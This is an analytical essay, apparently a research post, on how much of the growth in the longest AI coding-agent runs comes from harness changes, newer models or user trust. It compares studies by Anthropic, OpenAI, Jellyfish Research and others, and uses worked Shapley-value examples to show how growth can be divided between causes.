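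Part of that gap exists because experts bring different work. After controlling for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, Anthropic found 9% more actions for each level of expertise. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% (1.09⁴), compared with a raw difference of 140%. Users therefore seem to affect run length even when the model family stays the same, though the figure counts actions rather than minutes, and expertise isn't the same as trust.

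The resources a user gives the agent can affect run length more. In *Building to the Test* (2026), Claude's runs took about 17 to 27 minutes without an oracle (a set of checks it could run on its own work) and 65 to 221 minutes with one. All runs used the same harness version. A team that writes better tests could therefore get much longer runs without changing the model or the harness.

### Does smooth growth rule out better models?

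Anthropic argues that better models can't be the only cause of longer runs, because the 99.9th percentile of run length rose smoothly across model releases. If run length depended only on capability, it should have jumped sharply at each launch. Anthropic points instead to experienced users building trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements, all of which happen gradually.

The argument is weaker than it looks because people don't all switch to a new model at once. Suppose the 99.9th percentile is 25 minutes with an old model and 45 with a new one, and runs become rarer with length at the fourfold rate above. The table shows the 99.9th percentile for both models combined as people switch.

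| Share of runs on the new model | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25 minutes |
| 25% | 31 minutes |
| 50% | 36 minutes |
| 75% | 41 minutes |
| 100% | 45 minutes |

If the switch took ten weeks, the curve would rise smoothly for ten weeks, although the model was the only thing that changed.

Users may also need time to find out what a new model can do. In Jellyfish Research's data, the 99.9th percentile for Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes. For Opus 4.7, it started lower, rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 by late April 2026. These figures show a temporary rise and little lasting change, since 90 minutes is within the older model's range, though Jellyfish Research concludes that new models increase the time agents can run. The rise may also reflect early adopters saving their largest jobs for the new model.

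Anthropic's chart plots a seven-day average, which would spread a one-day jump over a week. A week-long rise would still stand out on a chart covering several months, so the averaging does less than gradual adoption to smooth the curve.

The AI newsletter Latent Space reads the same chart differently. It says the percentile dipped when the number of users doubled, then rebounded with the release of Opus 4.6. If so, at least one launch did coincide with a visible rise, but this is a single case, and the mix of users was changing at the same time.

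Smooth growth is equally poor evidence for separating the effect of trust from that of the harness. Anthropic says the product "improves daily", and many small updates would produce a smooth curve, just as growing trust would. The smoothness is better evidence against one large change to the model or the harness that reached everyone on the same day.

Comparing the curve with the dates of changes to Claude Code would be a better test, but the study doesn't do this. Claude Code's loop and goal commands came too late to explain the rise. Automatic compaction could explain it only if Anthropic introduced or changed the feature during those months. If Claude Code already had it before October, only a better summary, a different trigger or a larger window could have contributed.

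Independent data suggest that compaction could affect the longest runs without affecting the median. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed sessions from 43 developers, including its own authors, who used Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. Its counts imply about 19,600 Claude Code runs and 179 mid-run compactions, so at most 0.9% of runs were compacted partway through. That is far too few to affect the median but up to nine times as many runs as are in the top 0.1%, so a change to compaction could plausibly have moved the 99.9th percentile. Mid-run compaction was more common in Codex, affecting at most 6% of runs, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to its shorter context window.

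### What other datasets count as a run

Several independent datasets also have a short median and a very long tail. Their definitions differ too much for a comparison of their figures to show a trend.

| Source | Users | Period | What counts as a run | Median | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All interactive Claude Code users | October 2025 to January 2026 | From the start of work until Claude finishes or asks, or the user interrupts | 45 seconds | Under 25 minutes, rising to over 45 |
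| Jellyfish Research | Companies using Claude Code | To late April 2026 | The minutes between human inputs, including idle gaps | 1 minute | 94 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues | Developers who shared Claude Code logs | To September 2026 | The agent's response to one prompt | About 20 seconds | 55 minutes |
| Zhu and colleagues | 43 developers using Claude Code or Codex | September 2025 to June 2026 | From the user's message to the final response, including waits for tools | Not given (mean 4.3 minutes) | Not given |

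Jellyfish Research's median is an artifact of its formula, which subtracts the starting minute from the ending minute and adds one. Every run therefore counts as at least one minute, even if it lasted 20 seconds. Jellyfish's 94-minute figure is more informative, but it includes idle time. It may also include unattended runs, because the data have no field for how a run started.

In a small sample of the longest runs, one agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process, and another only checked something every ten minutes. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of all calls but 85% of the time spent on tools. The longest runs can therefore get longer without the model doing more work, either because tests are slower or because the harness has longer timeouts and lets agents keep waiting.

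*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains nearly 18,000 sessions from public code repositories whose developers had chosen to log their agents. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. These developers are early adopters who work publicly, so they may not resemble Anthropic's users as a whole.

They found that Claude asked for clarification in about 3% of runs, while users interrupted 3.5–5.2% of them. Anthropic had found that Claude stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. The two teams used different classifiers and populations, and Claude Code may have changed between the studies.

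Developers in the dataset also handed over more of the coding without interrupting the agent less, which casts doubt on the simple idea that people interrupt agents less as they trust them more. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months, while the rate of interruptions stayed about the same. That rate also varied little with how much of the code the agent wrote.

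Messages from the harness are another source of disagreement. *TraceDance* (2026) found that people wrote only 5.8 of the 7.8 input messages in an average Claude Code session. The harness generated the rest, including reminders and instructions, under the same "user" label. An average session had 23.7 steps, or 3.0 per input message and 4.1 per message that a person wrote. In OpenClaw, another agent harness, the figures are 1.3 and 4.1, because people wrote less than a third of the input messages. Not every automatic message starts a run, and counting them all as starts would make OpenClaw's runs look about a third as long.

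### OpenAI's study of Codex

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, published in June 2026, reports much larger figures. The heaviest users among OpenAI's staff, at the 99th percentile, regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day. This figure adds up the time of several agents working in parallel, so it is not the length of a single run.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), the research paper behind the announcement, puts the 99th percentile at about 71 hours of agent work a day and the median employee at 2.5 hours on June 11. Those 71 hours could come from three agents working almost around the clock, or from 40 runs averaging an hour and three quarters. The study doesn't report the length of individual runs, so it can't show whether runs got longer or people started more of them.

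During one week, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI had at least five agents running at once at some point, while about two thirds of outside users never had more than one running at a time.

The counting method also matters. Johnston and colleagues include gaps of up to 30 minutes between the model's responses and remove longer ones, so a 29-minute test would add 29 minutes and a 31-minute test would add nothing. They also exclude runs started by batch scripts.

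The comparison between groups is the most useful part for finding causes. OpenAI does not limit its staff's usage, whereas outside users have allowances that depend on their plans. Between April 7 and June 11, daily agent time at the 99th percentile grew by nearly 88% among staff, about 50% among individual users and roughly 25% among users with business accounts. Johnston and colleagues argue that groups with access to the same model would use it in similar ways if use depended only on the model's capability. They point instead to context, such as access to files and systems, skills, management expectations and review processes.

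Usage limits may explain part of the gap, but the comparison can't isolate their effect. OpenAI's staff also know the tools better, share advice and had training sessions during a company-wide effort to adopt Codex. The number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold in the first half of the year, so newcomers may have held back growth at the 99th percentile outside the company. Staff may also have been faster than outside users to adopt Codex's goal command, which arrived on April 30, in the middle of the period.

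OpenAI also estimated how long users' requests would take an experienced person, which is different from how long the agents ran. In December 2025, 2.1% of sampled individual users made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours of human work. By May 2026, 25.6% did. The share making at least one request estimated at more than an hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2% over the same period.

A model made the estimates by reading the requests, and OpenAI calls them "directional rather than exact". METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) tested a similar method against 34 human estimates. The model's figures were within a factor of two to three on average, so a task rated at eight hours might take three. If the error stayed constant over time, it would shift the threshold but not create a trend.

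These shares could also rise because people made more requests, each of which could cross the threshold. If requests were independent and their difficulty hadn't changed, users would have needed about 2.8 times as many to produce the one-hour increase and about 14 times as many to produce the eight-hour increase. More frequent use could plausibly explain much of the first increase but probably not the second, so people seem to have given Codex harder tasks. OpenAI credits both stronger models and new product features for the wider range of tasks Codex can handle, but doesn't separate their effects.

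### Dividing the growth between causes

Even with perfect data, how to divide the growth depends on how the causes interact. In an invented example, the 99.9th percentile starts at 25 minutes. A new harness with the old model raises it to 33, and a new model in the old harness raises it to 30. Together they raise it to 45, which is 7 minutes more than the two separate increases would give.

The separate effects are 8 and 5 minutes, but the combined effect is 20. The remaining 7 minutes come from the interaction between the new harness and the new model. A longer timeout, for example, helps more when the model can use the extra time.

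If the harness changes first, it gets credit for 8 minutes and the model gets credit for 12. If the model changes first, it gets 5 and the harness gets 15. The harness's share is therefore 40% or 75%, depending on the order. Averaging the two orders gives the harness 11.5 minutes and the model 8.5. This average is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed for dividing the gains from cooperation.

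The method extends to users' trust, but with three causes it needs eight measurements instead of four. The table continues the example.

| What has changed | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 minutes |
| Harness | 33 minutes |
| Model | 30 minutes |
| Trust | 28 minutes |
| Harness and model | 45 minutes |
| Harness and trust | 39 minutes |
| Model and trust | 36 minutes |
| All three | 55 minutes |

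There are six orders in which the three changes could happen, and each divides the 30 minutes of growth differently.

| Order | Harness | Model | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness, model, trust | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Harness, trust, model | 8 | 16 | 6 |
| Model, harness, trust | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Model, trust, harness | 19 | 5 | 6 |
| Trust, harness, model | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Trust, model, harness | 19 | 8 | 3 |
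| Average | 13.3 | 10.3 | 6.3 |

On average, the harness accounts for 44% of the growth, the model for 34% and trust for 21%. The harness's share ranges from 27% to 63%, depending on the order in which the calculation changes the three factors. The average is a convention for dividing the interaction among them, so a careful study would also publish the range and all eight measurements.

Interactions like these are likely in practice. Compaction hurt one model trained without it, and Anthropic could remove its context resets only after the model improved. Trust is even harder to treat as a separate cause, because people may trust an agent more when its model improves. Some of the growth credited to trust would then come from the model.

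A cause can also have a negative share of the growth. Anthropic notes that more capable models could finish the same work faster and that subagents let more work happen at once, both of which shorten runs. If a new model cut the longest runs from 25 minutes to 20 and a new harness then raised them to 45, net growth would be 20 minutes. The harness added 25 minutes, so its share would be 125%, and the model's would be −25%.

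### The data a real division would need

The companies that run coding agents could produce most of these measurements. The most direct way is to randomly assign users to the old or new harness and, separately, to the old or new model. The four groups would give the four figures in the two-cause example. Trust can't be assigned, but a company could randomly vary a setting that depends on it, such as whether it offers automatic approval from the first session.

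If random assignment isn't possible, a staggered release gives similar information. A company might raise a timeout for half its users on one date and for the other half three weeks later. During those three weeks, both groups have the same models and holidays, so a difference that appears between them probably comes from the timeout.

Following a fixed group of users removes the effect of newcomers. If the 99.9th percentile rose for people who had joined before October but stayed flat for all users, new users would be hiding the growth. The users in the fixed group would still gain experience, so this method can't separate the effect of trust from that of product updates.

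Recorded stop reasons would give an upper bound on the effect of a limit, even without an experiment. Suppose that in a log of 10,000 runs, the tenth-longest, which marks the 99.9th percentile, lasts 25 minutes, and only two runs ended at a timeout. Raising the timeout could lengthen only those two. At most, both would move from below the top ten to the very top, making the run that was eighth-longest the tenth-longest. At the fourfold rate used earlier, that run would last about 28 minutes, so the higher timeout could add about 3 minutes to the percentile. This bound doesn't account for agents that finish early because they know about the limit, or users who assign bigger jobs once the limit is higher.

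Measuring the longest runs also requires very large samples. In a group of 100,000 runs, about 100 are above the 99.9th percentile, and that number would vary by about 10% by chance. The resulting error in the percentile is about 5%, or more if a few users account for many of the long runs. Anthropic has enough data for this, but the University of Washington's public traces contain only about 38,000 runs, so about 38 are above the 99.9th percentile.

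### What the evidence allows

None of these studies shows how much of the growth comes from the harness. Anthropic says it can't measure the changes "in isolation" and reports only their net result. The median run's length barely changed, so the growth left to explain is the rise of about 80% at the 99.9th percentile.

In the same-model experiments, ordinary differences between harnesses made runs 10% to 40% longer. Growth compounds, so two successive increases of 34% produce 80% growth, and each accounts for half of it. By that measure, a 10% increase would account for about a sixth of the 80% growth in Claude Code's longest runs, and a 40% increase for a little over half. This is only a rough guide, because the experiments compared different harnesses on fairly short tasks, while Anthropic's users had successive versions of one harness and the growth was in the longest runs.

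The growth doesn't have to come from better models. Moving from novice to expert was associated with 41% more actions per prompt. Combined with a 40% increase from the harness, a change of that size would nearly double run length. Few users can have moved that far in three months, though, and the expertise figure describes average sessions rather than the longest ones.

The evidence also allows for a large contribution from models. METR's finding that product harnesses had no measurable advantage is weak evidence about run length, as is the reported 40-fold gap in token use. But adding a planner and an evaluator made one run 18 times as long with the same model. If a few users had built similar loops by January, those loops could explain all the growth in the top thousandth. The published data are therefore consistent with harnesses accounting for anywhere from almost none to all of the increase.
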